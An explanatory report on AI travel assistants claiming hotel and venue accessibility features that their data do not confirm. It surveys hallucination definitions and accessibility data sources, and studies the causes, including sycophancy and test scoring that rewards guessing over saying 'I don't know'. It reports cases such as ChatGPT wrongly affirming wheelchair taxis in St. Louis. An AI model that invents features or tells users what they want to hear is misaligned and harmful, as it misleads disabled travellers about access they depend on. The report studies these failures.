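# False Accessibility and Amenity Claims in AI Recommendations

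## What is a hallucinated accessibility claim?

A hallucinated accessibility claim is a statement by an AI system recommending hotels, restaurants or venues that a place has an accessibility feature, such as a lift, a level entrance or a hearing loop (a cable that transmits a speaker's voice directly to hearing aids), when nothing in the information available to the system establishes it. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for a hotel in Lisbon without steps at the door. The chatbot names one and says the entrance is level with the pavement, although the hotel's listing does not mention the entrance. The entrance may be level or may have four steps, and the traveller cannot tell which from the chatbot's answer.

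An *accessibility feature* is any physical, sensory or organisational provision that a disabled person may need, such as a step-free entrance or staff who know how to guide a blind guest. *Amenity* is a broader term for any facility or equipment a place offers, whether or not it concerns disability. A swimming pool is an amenity. A lift is both, because it is a convenience for most guests but some cannot reach their room without it.

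The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Disability* (2023), estimates that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, live with a significant disability. Many of them don't need a ramp, and many people outside that count do. The UN World Tourism Organization (UNWTO), in *Accessible Tourism for All* (2016), also includes people who are pregnant, injured, old or carrying large suitcases. Armenio and Leonelli (2026), in *Measuring the Inaccessible*, a study of archaeological parks, cite an estimate that access requirements affect about one person in three when travelling companions and the effects of ageing are included. It is much less clear how many of these people ask AI systems about access. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes disabled people as early and intensive adopters of language models, but its evidence comes from interviews and researchers' accounts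 of their own use, which can show that some people rely heavily on these tools but not how common that is.

The claims appear in several kinds of product. Some people plan a whole trip with an assistant. Others search for a venue or restaurant by feature, or ask about one place by name. *MAP* (Armitage, Tsochantaridis and colleagues, 2026), a standardised test of AI systems on real places in Zurich, includes both of these last two kinds of query. One is whether the Stadthaus has a hearing loop, and another is a request for a sports venue in the Höngg district with clear signs and a tactile guidance system. Generated property listings differ because they are not answers to a user's question. *Large Language Models in the Travel Domain* (Di Meglio, Somma and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking platform, CaleidoHotels, whose developers used language models to turn several providers' uneven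 catalogues into uniform hotel descriptions. Readers may not know that a model wrote such descriptions.

### How a model comes to describe a hotel

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes an answer by making that prediction over and over. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the US government, notes that this can produce sentences that sound right without any understanding of their meaning. Its example is a system that reports a bus stop in a photograph of a street that has none.

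The material for a recommendation can come from the model's memory, which consists of patterns it learned in training about the hotel and about hotels in general. It can also come from a record that the developer's software gives the model. At CaleidoHotels, this record lists a property's features under headings such as recreation, dining and rooms, and under one version of the instructions, the model must treat that list as its only source. The system can also fetch web pages or database entries while it answers, which is called *retrieval*. One paragraph may well combine all three, taking the lift from a record, the breakfast hours from a web page and the level entrance from memory, and the text may not show which detail came from which source. *Grounding* is the attempt to prevent this by restricting a system's statements to what identified data support.

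### Faithful to the data, true of the place

Researchers have never fully agreed on what "hallucination" means. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the term's use in the field to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) applied the term to summaries, defining a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. The hallucination is *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material in the document and *extrinsic* if it adds material that isn't there.

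Under that definition, a hallucinated claim can be true. One of the news articles in the study concerned a London mayoral election and did not give the year. A model added "2016", which was correct but had no support in the article. But annotators who examined summaries of 500 articles found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so the percentage is not a reliable estimate for today's assistants.

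Once chatbots began answering questions without a source document, many writers extended "hallucination" to cover any fluent factual error. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, lists both "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two problems should be kept separate because they need different remedies. In one of its examples, a model whose training ended in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is out of date, but it agrees with everything the model learned, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. In another example, the input document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks where they took place *according to the document*, and the model answers Paris. *HalluLens* counts this answer as a hallucination because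 it contradicts the document, even though it is true.

The distinction that matters for hotels is between *faithfulness* and *factual accuracy*. A text is faithful if it agrees with the data behind it, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. It can be either without being the other. Armenio and Leonelli found that the Valle dei Templi, an archaeological park in Sicily, is officially designated "fully accessible", while independent reports mention steep gradients and scarce accessible parking. A model that repeats the designation is faithful to the official source but may still send a wheelchair user up a slope they cannot climb.

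Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions of hallucination. Their scheme requires an evaluator to name a reference (a document, a database, the real world) and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim *c* in an answer to an input *x* then receives a value T(*x*, *c*), which is true, false or unknown, and the answer hallucinates if and only if T(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim. Naming the reference is useful, but the scheme gives an awkward result when the reference is a hotel record with a blank entry for the shower. A claim that invents a roll-in shower is then *unknown*, so it is not a hallucination under this scheme, although Maynez and colleagues would count it as one.

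In this report, a hallucinated accessibility claim is an *unsupported claim*, meaning a statement that the system's input data do not confirm, whether or not it is true. A *false claim* is a statement that contradicts the actual conditions at the place, whatever the data contain.

An unsupported accessibility claim can be a problem even if it turns out to be true, because a traveller who reads ten such claims about ten hotels can't tell which are true before setting off. Maynez and colleagues defended unsupported but correct additions to news summaries, where background knowledge can improve the text, but that defence seems much weaker for claims about access.

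### A sample record

The following record belongs to an invented hotel, the Alder. A *null* field is an entry that holds no value.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Lift | yes |
| "Accessible rooms" | yes |
| Step-free entrance | null |
| Roll-in shower | null |
| Hearing loop | no |

A roll-in shower has no raised edge, so a person can enter it in a shower wheelchair. A model might write the following four sentences from the record.

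| Sentence | Status against the record |
|---|---|
| "The Alder has a lift." | supported |
| "You can enter from the street without any steps." | unsupported |
| "Its accessible rooms come with roll-in showers." | unsupported |
| "Reception has a hearing loop." | contradicted |

These labels correspond to a standard way of checking texts by machine. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes evaluators that classify the relation between a text and its source as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Strictly speaking, the sentence about the hearing loop is also unsupported, but the separate label marks the worse case, in which the data contained the answer and the model wrote the opposite.

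The sentence about showers is the easiest to wrongly accept, because it looks like an inference from "accessible rooms: yes". Hotels use that phrase for rooms with grab rails and a bathtub as well as for rooms with a level shower, so the entry doesn't show which kind the hotel has. "The lift serves every floor" also goes beyond the record, which lists a lift but not the floors it serves. A sentence can also combine several claims, which a checker has to separate before grading. For example, "The Alder offers a lift and step-free access throughout" contains one supported claim and one unsupported claim.

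None of the labels establishes what a guest will find. If the entrance is level, the second sentence is true but still unsupported. If the owners removed the lift last winter and nobody updated the record, the first sentence is faithful but false. If they installed a hearing loop last week, the contradicted sentence is true. How often real records have such problems is a question about the data, separate from how the model uses them.

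### Present, absent, unknown

A feature in a record can be confirmed present, confirmed absent or unknown. The Alder's lift is confirmed present and its hearing loop confirmed absent, but it is unknown whether the entrance is level. A guest who needs a hearing loop can therefore rule the hotel out, but one who needs a level entrance would have to phone to check.

Unknown is easily mistaken for yes or no. "The Alder has no step-free entrance" is as unsupported as the claim that it has one. If the entrance is level, that statement is a *false no*, since it denies a feature that exists. A *false yes* asserts a feature that is missing. A system can avoid both by *abstention*, which means declining to make a claim when it has insufficient evidence.

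A field can be blank for more than one reason. Armitage and colleagues set a field to null when they have no data, or when their sources disagree and they cannot yet resolve the conflict. A model may also need instructions on how to interpret a blank. CaleidoHotels had to specify in its instructions that "no info", or an empty category, means the model has no information about that category.

The third state also complicates the grading of answers. For questions about a named place, Armitage and colleagues label an answer *Safe* if it gives a definite answer on every requested feature and all its claims match their reference data, and *Contradictory* if at least one claim conflicts with those data. *Unverified* covers most other cases, including answers in which the assistant admits it could not find out and answers that add a confident claim the reference data neither confirm nor refute.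 These two kinds of answer are very different for someone deciding whether to book, so a high count of Unverified answers is hard to interpret without knowing how many there are of each.

### Accessible to whom?

The examples so far have treated features one at a time because "accessible" does not name a single property that a building has or lacks. WHO describes disability as the result of an interaction between a health condition and a range of environmental and personal factors. Similarly, Armenio and Leonelli describe the accessibility of places as a relationship between people and their surroundings.

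The features in the Zurich test give some idea of how much access needs vary. A person with a mobility impairment may need a step-free entrance or an accessible parking space. Someone with low vision may depend on tactile paving, a textured strip that leads to the door. A deaf guest asleep in a hotel room needs a fire alarm that flashes. For a person with a cognitive disability, simplified instructions might matter most. The deaf guest has no particular use for the Alder's lift, and most wheelchair users don't need the hearing loop it lacks.

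Needs differ just as much within a single category. For *Accessibility for Whom?*, Li, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) showed 52 photographs of pavement barriers to 190 people who use canes, walkers, mobility scooters or wheelchairs, and asked whether they felt confident of getting past. The groups largely agreed about the mildest and most severe barriers but disagreed about those in the middle, where cane users were more likely to judge a barrier passable and scooter users were more likely to see a problem. The study covers only judgements of pavement photographs, but the pattern is unsurprising. The paper also gives the example of two stairs down to a street, which a person on crutches may manage but a person in a motorised wheelchair cannot.

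For *Accessibility Scout*, Huang, Froehlich and colleagues (2025) interviewed six people who use a wheelchair every day and found that each attended to different things in the same kind of picture. One said his requirements change with the purpose, since a permanent home has to meet demands that a temporary residence does not. Another said, "There's different levels of wheelchair accessibility." Six is a tiny sample, but it is enough to show that one label cannot fit every wheelchair user.

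### The access chain

A visit also depends on a sequence of features, its *access chain*, and fails if any one of them is missing. UNWTO warns against "accessibility islands" and questions the value of a fully accessible hotel if the transport to it is not accessible. For a wheelchair user at the Alder, the chain might include a taxi with a ramp, the entrance, the lift, the bedroom door and the shower. The record confirms one of these links. An average across features would hide the problem, because a flight of steps at one link would make the visit fail even if the other four were excellent.

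Suppose that a visit depends on five features and that each statement about them has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Errors about one hotel probably cluster, so the true figure would be somewhat higher, but even when each claim is likely to be right, there can still be a large chance that at least one is wrong.

UNWTO's *How to apply ISO Standard 21902*, a guide to the international standard on accessible tourism, advises travel agencies and booking platforms to evaluate every link before offering a product as accessible. It also tells them to measure heights, widths and slopes and to gather photographs, so that customers can judge whether a place meets their requirements. The Alder's record confirms only one link, the lift, and contains no measurements, so a wheelchair user can't tell from it whether their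 chair fits through the lift door.

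## What accessibility data exist, and how reliable are they?

A record like the Alder's may have been filled in by the owner, a volunteer mapmaker, a former guest or a trained surveyor. Once the entry has passed through a few databases, a model may be unable to identify which of them did it. That matters because they use different definitions, and some never look at the place again. *Provenance* is the record of where information came from, who checked it and when.

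### What businesses declare

*Self-declared data* are accessibility information that a business supplies about itself without an outside check. Tourist boards encourage businesses to produce them. *Checklist for Developing your Access Welcome Guide* (2025), written by the Irish tourist board Fáilte Ireland for hotels and guest houses, lists features, each with a tick box and sample wording for the business's own access guide. Some of the wording says that a feature is missing, for instance that there is no bus stop within 150 metres. VisitEngland's *Update on Accessibility information initiatives* (2024) offers free questionnaires for six types of business. It also tells owners that online travel agents and search sites may ask for the same information. A hotel's website and its page on a booking platform can therefore agree simply because the same person filled in both.

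A ticked box on an accessibility form can cover more than a reader would expect. *List your venue* (2025) is the form on which venues describe themselves to Euan's Guide, a British disabled access charity. Its definition of "lift to all areas" includes a stairlift, and a step-free entrance may rely on a temporary ramp. Other definitions are strict. A wheelchair-accessible bathroom with a roll-in shower needs a turning space of 1,500 by 1,500 mm and a door at least 750 mm wide, or 800 mm in Scotland and Ireland. Owners can read the definitions as they fill in the form, but a database that imports only the ticks omits them.

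The form handles missing answers less well. Owners answer yes or no to each group of features, then tick the features they have, and are advised to share whatever is relevant. An unticked hearing loop could therefore mean that the venue has none, that the owner didn't know, or that the owner didn't finish the form.

VisitEngland has become wary of asking owners for much more than ticked boxes. From 2007 it supplied a template for businesses to write their own detailed accessibility guides, including technical measurements. It closed that service in June 2024 because the software was out of date and because it worried that most of the people taking the measurements had no training in access audits, which put accuracy at risk. That concern is a judgement about risk, not a measured error rate. Businesses that want a detailed guide can now pay AccessAble, a survey company that partners with VisitEngland,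 to produce one.

### Crowd maps and visitor reviews

Volunteers supply much of the rest. OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that anyone can edit, and contributors can attach a wheelchair tag to a place. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:wheelchair* defines the main values:

| Value | Entrance | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no step | no steps |
| limited | one step, no higher than 7 cm | the most important rooms have no steps |
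| no | a step higher than 7 cm | the important rooms are not accessible |

Contributors should add the tag only if they are sure, because they have seen a sign, visited the place or heard from a wheelchair user. In the United States, "yes" also marks a place that complies with the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the civil rights law on which the country's building standards for access are based. A "yes" can therefore be based on a quick look at the entrance or on compliance with a legal standard. It doesn't cover the toilet, which has a separate tag.

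OpenStreetMap handles missing accessibility data better than outdated data. Its wheelchair tag has no default value, and the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Key:toilets:wheelchair* states that a missing tag means unknown. But the tag definitions set no date for rechecking, so a place that adds a step after being tagged "yes" keeps that tag until another volunteer notices the change.

Many people see these data through Wheelmap, a site and app from the German nonprofit Sozialhelden. According to Wikipedia's *Wheelmap.org*, anyone can add a traffic-light rating, and unrated places appear in grey. Sozialhelden's *Wheelmap*, the app's store listing, counts about one million places rated by volunteers and another million from partners such as Foursquare. The world surely has many more restaurants, shops and bus stops than that. The ratings also cover only wheelchair access. State of the Map Europe's *What's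 next in accessibility tagging?* (2025), the announcement of a workshop for mapmakers, calls OpenStreetMap's access tagging "very wheelchair-centric" and lists blindness, hearing impairment and learning disability among the subjects with missing tags. In *Proposal:Mobility Access Tags*, a contributor's draft replacement for the wheelchair tag, DesktopGEO (2026) objects that the tag is too narrow even for mobility, because it overlooks people on crutches or with walking frames.

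Google Maps also shows access attributes, such as a wheelchair-accessible entrance. The Swiss Paraplegic Group, which recommends the Swiss app Ginto to its readers, says Ginto gives far more detail than Google Maps, including door widths, toilet heights and the number of disabled parking spaces.

Reviews by disabled visitors are a different kind of evidence because the writer has tried to get in. Euan's Guide publishes thousands of them. It lets reviewers use chatbots for spelling, grammar and structure if the review contains first-hand information about access, and warns that generated text can be too general. This policy seems sensible for people who find writing difficult, but readers would probably struggle to tell a detail the reviewer remembered from one the chatbot added.

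The larger limitation is that few people write reviews. In Euan's Guide's *Access Survey Results 2025* (2026), only 7% of respondents said they review a place on the site when its access is good, and 6% when it is bad, even though they were all willing to fill in the charity's survey. The accessibility of a place without reviews remains unknown, and a review describes only what one visitor, whose needs may differ from the reader's, found on the day.

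### Surveys on site

*Surveyed data* are accessibility information that someone records on site while following a fixed protocol. AccessAble collects such data across the UK and Ireland. Its *About Our Website, App, and Organisation* describes a surveyor who visits with a handheld computer, takes measurements and photographs, and fills in a template with room for more than 1,000 pieces of information per venue. AccessAble says its surveyors collect facts that disabled people have asked for and don't rate venues, leaving visitors to judge for themselves. VisitEngland says AccessAble covers over 70,000 venues. Hotels are a small part of that total. AccessAble lists more than 1,000 of them, compared with 3,500 restaurants and 8,000 shops.

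Some of these surveys are done without a visit, although the company still says that a trained surveyor goes to every venue. Small and medium-sized businesses can now choose a "Guided Assessment", in which the surveyor watches over a video call while the owner walks around with a phone and a tape measure. Most take between 30 and 60 minutes, and VisitEngland gives a price of £85 plus tax for a small café. According to AccessAble's *FAQ's*, larger or more complex venues are assessed on site. The video method may work nearly as well for a café with one door, but it relies on the owner to read the tape measure correctly.

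According to AccessAble's *This week we've updated Access Guides to…*, it keeps its guides current by phoning more than 70,000 venues each year and sending a surveyor back to those that report a change. This is much more than most sources do. But it relies on whoever answers the phone, who may not think a new door worth mentioning, and AccessAble itself justifies its surveys by arguing that phoning venues is not enough. Islington Council's *Access guides review outcomes* reports that the London council is paying for more frequent site visits between 2025 and 2028 to keep its online guides up to date, presumably because it found the earlier schedule too slow.

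Inhelder (2025), in *Informationen zur Zugänglichkeit im Tourismus*, a presentation by the managing director of the Ginto app, distinguishes professional entries checked by a specialist organisation from entries checked by the venue itself and community entries that nobody has checked. Many hotels check their own entries. Tourism4SDGs' *OK:GO Initiative* describes a scheme in which Swiss tourism businesses record their own access information with Ginto's technology and put a logo on their website that links to it. The logo shows that a hotel has published access information, regardless of its content. Swiss Paraplegic Group's *ginto app* adds that trained experts regularly check and update the data, but doesn't specify how often.

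Ginto's records also show how easily data can be misread when it passes from one system to another. *Accessibility*, the technical documentation of discover.swiss, a Swiss tourism data service that imports the records, explains that each place gets a separate grade for each kind of visitor, such as a blind person or someone in an electric wheelchair. Grade 1 means fully accessible, 2 partially and 3 poorly, while 0 means unknown. A program that sorts places from the lowest grade to the highest, without treating 0 separately, would list unknown places ahead of fully accessible ones.

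The sample record in the documentation also contains conflicting information. It lists the place as "partially accessible" for both manual and electric wheelchairs but tags it "rollstuhlgängig" (wheelchair accessible), even though the service has another tag for partial access. A model could copy either label and accurately reflect the record. This is one example for programmers, so it can't show how common such conflicts are.

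Coverage is also uneven across disabilities. In the Zurich data that Armitage and colleagues compiled from Ginto, Google Places and other sources, 82.7% of places had evidence about at least one mobility feature, but only 4.4% had evidence about any hearing feature.

### How often venue information is wrong

The figure that journalists quote comes from Euan's Guide's yearly survey. In 2022, 72% of respondents said they had found access information on a venue's website misleading, confusing or inaccurate. HuffPost UK's *It's 2023 And Venues Still Don't Understand How To Be Accessible* (2023) puts the number of respondents at 7,500. Euan's Guide reported a share of 76% for 2023, and Euan's Guide (2025) reported 77% for 2024, when more than 6,500 people took part.

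The latest edition, with over 4,400 respondents, has no results for that question. In the nearest equivalents, 47% find it difficult to get the access information they need before a visit, while 9% find it easy. 32% commonly find that facilities are not what they expected, for example because a hoist is missing or a lift is broken.

The 77% is the share of respondents in 2024 who had *ever* found confusing or inaccurate information on a venue's website, not the share of websites with errors. If 5% of websites were misleading and the errors were independent, someone who had checked 29 of them would have a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁹, or about 77%, of having found at least one misleading site. If half of all websites were misleading, checking two would give a 75% chance. The survey result is compatible with both rates, which would justify very different levels of trust in a hotel's website. The question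 also combines confusing information with inaccurate information, which is a more serious fault.

The respondents chose to answer an access charity's survey, so they are not a random sample of disabled people either. In 2024, more than half had experience of using a wheelchair and 13% had experience of a hearing aid or cochlear implant, so the results are probably more informative about ramps than about hearing loops.

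To measure the error rate, someone would have to visit a random sample of venues, check each feature and compare the results with what the venues had published. AccessAble's yearly calls could help by showing the share of venues whose access changes within twelve months, but AccessAble gives only the number of calls, 75,000 in one year.

There is more evidence about missing information. *Half of disabled consumers face access issues at live events*, an article by the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that 43.4% of people who had trouble booking live events were not given clear information about access at the venue. In the 2025 survey by Euan's Guide, 42% said that they avoid a venue if they can't find access information because they assume it is inaccessible, and 53% said that they phone or email; respondents could choose both. An accessible hotel can therefore lose guests because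 access information is missing, even if no one has made a false claim about it.

### The St. Louis taxis

*Impact of AI on Accessible Travel Will Be Negative Before Positive*, published on WheelchairTravel.org, a site run by a wheelchair user, gives an early example of a chatbot repeating bad data. The city government's website for St. Louis, Missouri, listed numerous providers of wheelchair-accessible taxis. The article reports that this information was at least 12 years old and that the city had been without such taxis for a decade. When asked, ChatGPT answered that the city "does have wheelchair accessible taxi services available". It also recommended Uber and Lyft, although St. Louis was not on the author's list of 17 cities where those companies offered wheelchair-accessible rides.

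This example is a single question put to an old version of ChatGPT. The article discusses the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI as current news, and ChatGPT has improved a great deal since. The author also inferred, but did not show, that ChatGPT got its information about taxis from the city's website. That inference is plausible for the taxis but less clearly right for Uber and Lyft, because a model that had read about accessible rides in other American cities could have made the same claim about St. Louis without drawing on the website.

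A stronger model could still be wrong about the taxis. If it searched the web, it might find both the city's page and a travel writer's complaint that the taxis are gone. Preferring the official source is reasonable for most questions, but here it would lead the model to trust the wrong page.

Counting the pages that repeat a claim is no safer. *Wheelchair Users Beware*, another article on the same site, describes how a false claim can appear on a dozen websites yet originate in one sponsored press release or one AI hallucination. A model that finds twelve pages in agreement may therefore have only one source, possibly another model's hallucination.

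### "Fully accessible" and the trade in badges

*Wheelchair Users Beware* mainly criticises accessibility awards and verifications. It argues that award winners frequently sponsor the organisations that hand out the awards, and that "verification" schemes do not score hotels against the ADA's design standards. The site's founder, who wrote the article, has seen entire US states marketed as "accessibility verified", which cannot mean that every pavement and hotel room in them is usable. The founder also once slept in an airport because an "accessibility verified" city, which the article does not name, had no wheelchair taxis. The article also cites a magazine that ranked Venice, which has many stepped bridges, as Europe's fifth most accessible city.

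The founder's rule is that the broader the claim, the less a traveller should trust it. A photograph of a roll-in shower with a folding bench is useful, but the phrase "fully accessible" is a reason for doubt, since no property suits every person with every disability. People who collect access data tend to agree. AccessAble asks "fully accessible to who?", and Antonia Lee-Bapty, managing director of Euan's Guide, told HuffPost UK that venues should avoid the phrase and state what they have. Sweeping negative claims are also unreliable. The founder, who has travelled to both Beijing and Moscow, rejects one writer's description of Beijing's transit system as "fully accessible" and another's of Moscow as "completely inaccessible".

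Not all disabled travellers share this hostility to badges. In the 2024 survey by Euan's Guide, 94% said that a recognised logo showing accessibility accreditation would make them more likely to visit a business. This doesn't show that existing logos are trustworthy. If anything, an undeserved logo is more harmful when it makes people more likely to visit.

The objection that venues pay to be assessed is much stronger against schemes that sell a grade than against AccessAble. Venues pay AccessAble too, but it gives them measurements and photographs that any visitor can check on arrival, and it doesn't grade them.

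People disagree about who should describe a place's accessibility. The founder wants hotels to do it on their own websites, but VisitEngland stopped supporting guides that venues made themselves because untrained staff were taking the measurements. Photographs avoid some of this problem, because an owner needs no training to take a picture of the shower.

### Errors that a faithful model would repeat

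The Alder's record has three entries with a value. Suppose that they came about as follows.

| Entry | How it got there | What a guest finds |
|---|---|---|
| Lift: yes | The owner ticked "lift to all areas" on a form that counts stairlifts | A stairlift |
| "Accessible rooms": yes | A booking platform copied it from the hotel's website six years ago | The hotel has since turned those rooms into offices |
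| Hearing loop: no | The owner left the box unticked, and a program stored the blank as "no" | A working loop at reception |

A model writes that the Alder has a lift and accessible rooms but no hearing loop. This matches the record but misleads a guest about all three features. The lift entry no longer includes the definition it was based on, the accessible rooms entry was correct when written but is out of date, and the hearing loop was recorded as a false "no" when its status was unknown. Comparing the text with the record cannot catch any of these errors, or a simple measuring mistake. Catching them requires an independent second source, or provenance that shows how old the entry is and who made it.

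A model that repeated its source data exactly would repeat the data's errors, but it would not invent a level entrance or roll-in showers. It is unclear what share of the errors in today's recommendations comes from the data rather than the models, because working that out would require an error rate for the data.

Gaps in the data also leave gaps in an assistant's answers. If Zurich's figures are at all typical, even an assistant that reported the data with perfect accuracy would often have information about a place for a wheelchair user but rarely for a deaf guest.

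## Why do models assert features their data do not confirm?

An assistant that kept strictly to the Alder's record would mention the lift and leave out the entrance and the showers, because those fields are null. Models sometimes fill such gaps instead, for several plausible reasons, and more than one can contribute to the same claim. The best evidence comes from an experiment that isolated the cause in a model trained on hotel managers' replies to reviews. The other reasons are linked to accessibility claims at least partly by inference.

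### Filling a blank with what is typical

The record has no value for the Alder's entrance, but a model has learned from a huge number of hotel descriptions what a hotel with a lift and accessible rooms usually offers. Since it writes by predicting likely words, it can produce "You can enter from the street without any steps" just because such sentences are common in descriptions of similar hotels.

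The nearest theory comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which argues mathematically that even a model trained on error-free text will produce errors. The proof shows that a model's error rate in writing statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate in the easier task of judging whether statements are valid. A model can't judge facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, unless it has seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), reached a similar result without considering answers such as "I don't know".

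Whether a hotel entrance has steps, like a person's birthday, may be recorded in one document or none. But the 20% result for birthdays doesn't carry over to entrances. The bound behind it subtracts 2 divided by the number of wrong answers, which is tiny for a birthday, with 364 wrong answers, but cancels the whole bound for a yes-or-no question about steps, with only one. Entrances also follow a partial pattern, since a new chain hotel is more likely to have a level entrance than a converted medieval inn. A model can use that pattern to be right more often than chance, which probably makes the remaining errors harder to notice. The idea that models fill blank access fields with whatever is typical is therefore an inference, though a natural one.

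### From "accessible rooms" to "roll-in showers"

When the model claims that the Alder's accessible rooms have roll-in showers, it starts from an entry that is filled in, but only with a broad label. It replaces that label with a specific feature that often appears alongside it in hotel text.

This error depends on the label, whereas filling a blank does not. Deleting "accessible rooms: yes" from the record would help distinguish the two. If the shower claim disappeared, the label was probably the cause. If the claim remained, the model was more likely describing a typical hotel. Without such a test, this explanation is also an inference, because both it and ordinary gap-filling fit the wording of the claim.

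Training may also favour specific answers over vague ones. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than the safer "sometime in autumn", and that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for leaving out doubtful details. For a hotel, the safer answer would be "The Alder has accessible rooms, but its record doesn't describe the showers."

### Repeating the traveller's need as a fact

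Suppose a traveller tells an assistant she wears hearing aids and asks whether the Alder would suit her. A model might reply that reception has a hearing loop, even though this contradicts the record, because her question makes hearing loops a likely topic and because people tend to prefer answers that meet their needs. A model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear is usually called *sycophancy*.

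Qin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Persuasion*, found a similar pattern in film recommendations. In one of their examples, a system presents *Mission: Impossible* as a comedy to someone who doesn't know the film. They studied a recommender built on GPT-3.5 that talked to simulated users, and had GPT-4o rate each explanation from 1 to 5 for consistency with the facts about the film. Low-rated explanations were closer to the user's earlier words, and further from the film's data, than high-rated ones.

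This is a correlation, and another result in the same paper complicates it. Qin and colleagues also built a recommender that checks each explanation against the film's data and rewrites it. On one of their two datasets, its explanations were more accurate than the older system's, even though they shared more words with the user (19.09 against 13.46 on a standard measure of overlap). They also shared more words with the film's data (14.76 against 12.30). Talking about the user's need therefore seems harmless if the system also checks the data.

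Qin and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to put user satisfaction ahead of accuracy, but their experiments don't test this. The experiments did show that repeated rounds of correction made explanations more credible but could make them less persuasive, often because the system simply deleted the false statements. A hotel recommendation would presumably also lose some of its appeal if the system deleted an invented hearing loop.

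A more recent survey, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), still lists inaccurate but persuasive explanations among the risks of these systems. It is uncertain whether the film result extends to accessibility. A thriller can be a little funny, but the Alder's record has a plain "no" for the hearing loop, which a model may be less likely to override.

### Questions that mention a disability

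If a stated need distorts answers, questions that mention a disability should get worse answers than questions that don't. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared the two using 234 neutral questions from six domains, including hospitality. Each question had nine disability-aware counterparts, one for each category of disability, for a total of 2,106. For example, a question about how parents can support their children's education at home became one about children with vision impairments.

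Twenty-one models answered the questions, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, rated the answers from 1 to 10 on relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. For 49% of the disability-aware questions, GPT-4o's answer scored at least 5% lower than its answer to the neutral version. The share was 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ranged from 23% to 57% across all the models. It was 35% for hospitality questions, the second-lowest of the six domains, and 42% for questions about hearing or mobility impairments.

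The rating behind these figures combines accuracy with completeness and clarity, so they are not hallucination rates, though Panda and colleagues interpret them as evidence of more factual errors. If the ratings are whole numbers, any drop exceeds 5%, and the measure counts drops without subtracting rises, so random variation alone could produce a sizeable share. The drops are probably not all noise, since a statistical test on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, found a significant difference for questions about vision. But disability-aware questions also require more specialised knowledge, so lower scores could reflect their difficulty. The models tested are also much less capable than current ones.

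One answer in *AccessEval* recommended a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. The model seems to have invented a product to match the user's need. Other answers suggested captions for people with visual impairments, or screen readers, which read text aloud, for people with hearing impairments. Repetition of the user's need can't explain those errors, because the features don't meet the need. It seems more likely that any mention of disability makes accessibility terms in general more probable, much as "accessible rooms" makes "roll-in shower" more probable. These examples come from general advice, however, and *AccessEval* did not test claims about named venues.

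### Training on details that the input lacks

The clearest demonstration comes from an attempt to automate hotel managers' replies to reviews. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) trained LLaMA2-70B-Chat, an open model from 2023, on real Tripadvisor reviews and replies.

Managers know things about their hotels that reviewers don't mention. In one training pair, a guest complains about a motel that has no reception office, and the manager's reply mentions the motel's kettle, microwave, toaster and fridge. The model is trained to reproduce the reply from the review. The review doesn't show that the motel has a toaster, so the model can't learn when to mention one. It learns that replies contain such details, and it includes them whether or not they are true.

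Wang and Ge tested this explanation by training two versions of the model. One version had only the reviews as input. For the other, they used GPT-4 to extract the facts that appeared only in each manager's reply, and added those facts to the training input. Three annotators then read each version's replies to 40 new negative reviews and counted the objective facts that neither appeared in the review nor followed from it.

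| Training input | Invented facts per reply |
|---|---|
| Review only | 5.825 |
| Review plus the facts used in the reply | 0.067 |

One reply from the review-only version contained nine invented facts, including a $5 million room renovation, a new restaurant and a ballroom for 500 guests.

Two other results support the explanation. Without this training, but with retrieved facts about the hotel where available, LLaMA2-70B-Chat invented only 0.283 facts per reply, so a general weakness of the model is unlikely to account for the nearly six per reply invented after training. Ordinary training on review-reply pairs also made the model's replies to positive reviews more like those of real managers, but made its replies to negative reviews less like them. This fits the explanation because replies to positive reviews contain fewer facts, so training on them should do less damage.

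The sample was small and the model is old. The annotators also counted unsupported facts, some of which may have been true. Even so, changing the training input nearly eliminated them, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation.

Applying this to listings requires a small inference. Suppose a developer trains a model on pairs of hotel records and descriptions written by the owners. The records often have no value for the shower, but an owner who has seen the bathroom writes "roll-in shower" anyway. A model trained on these pairs would learn to mention roll-in showers when the record doesn't list them, and could then write that the Alder has one.

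### Why a guess can beat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess when a field is blank, rather than say they have no information, because of how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. If a model gives the Alder a 60% chance of having a level entrance, its expected score for asserting one is 0.6 points.

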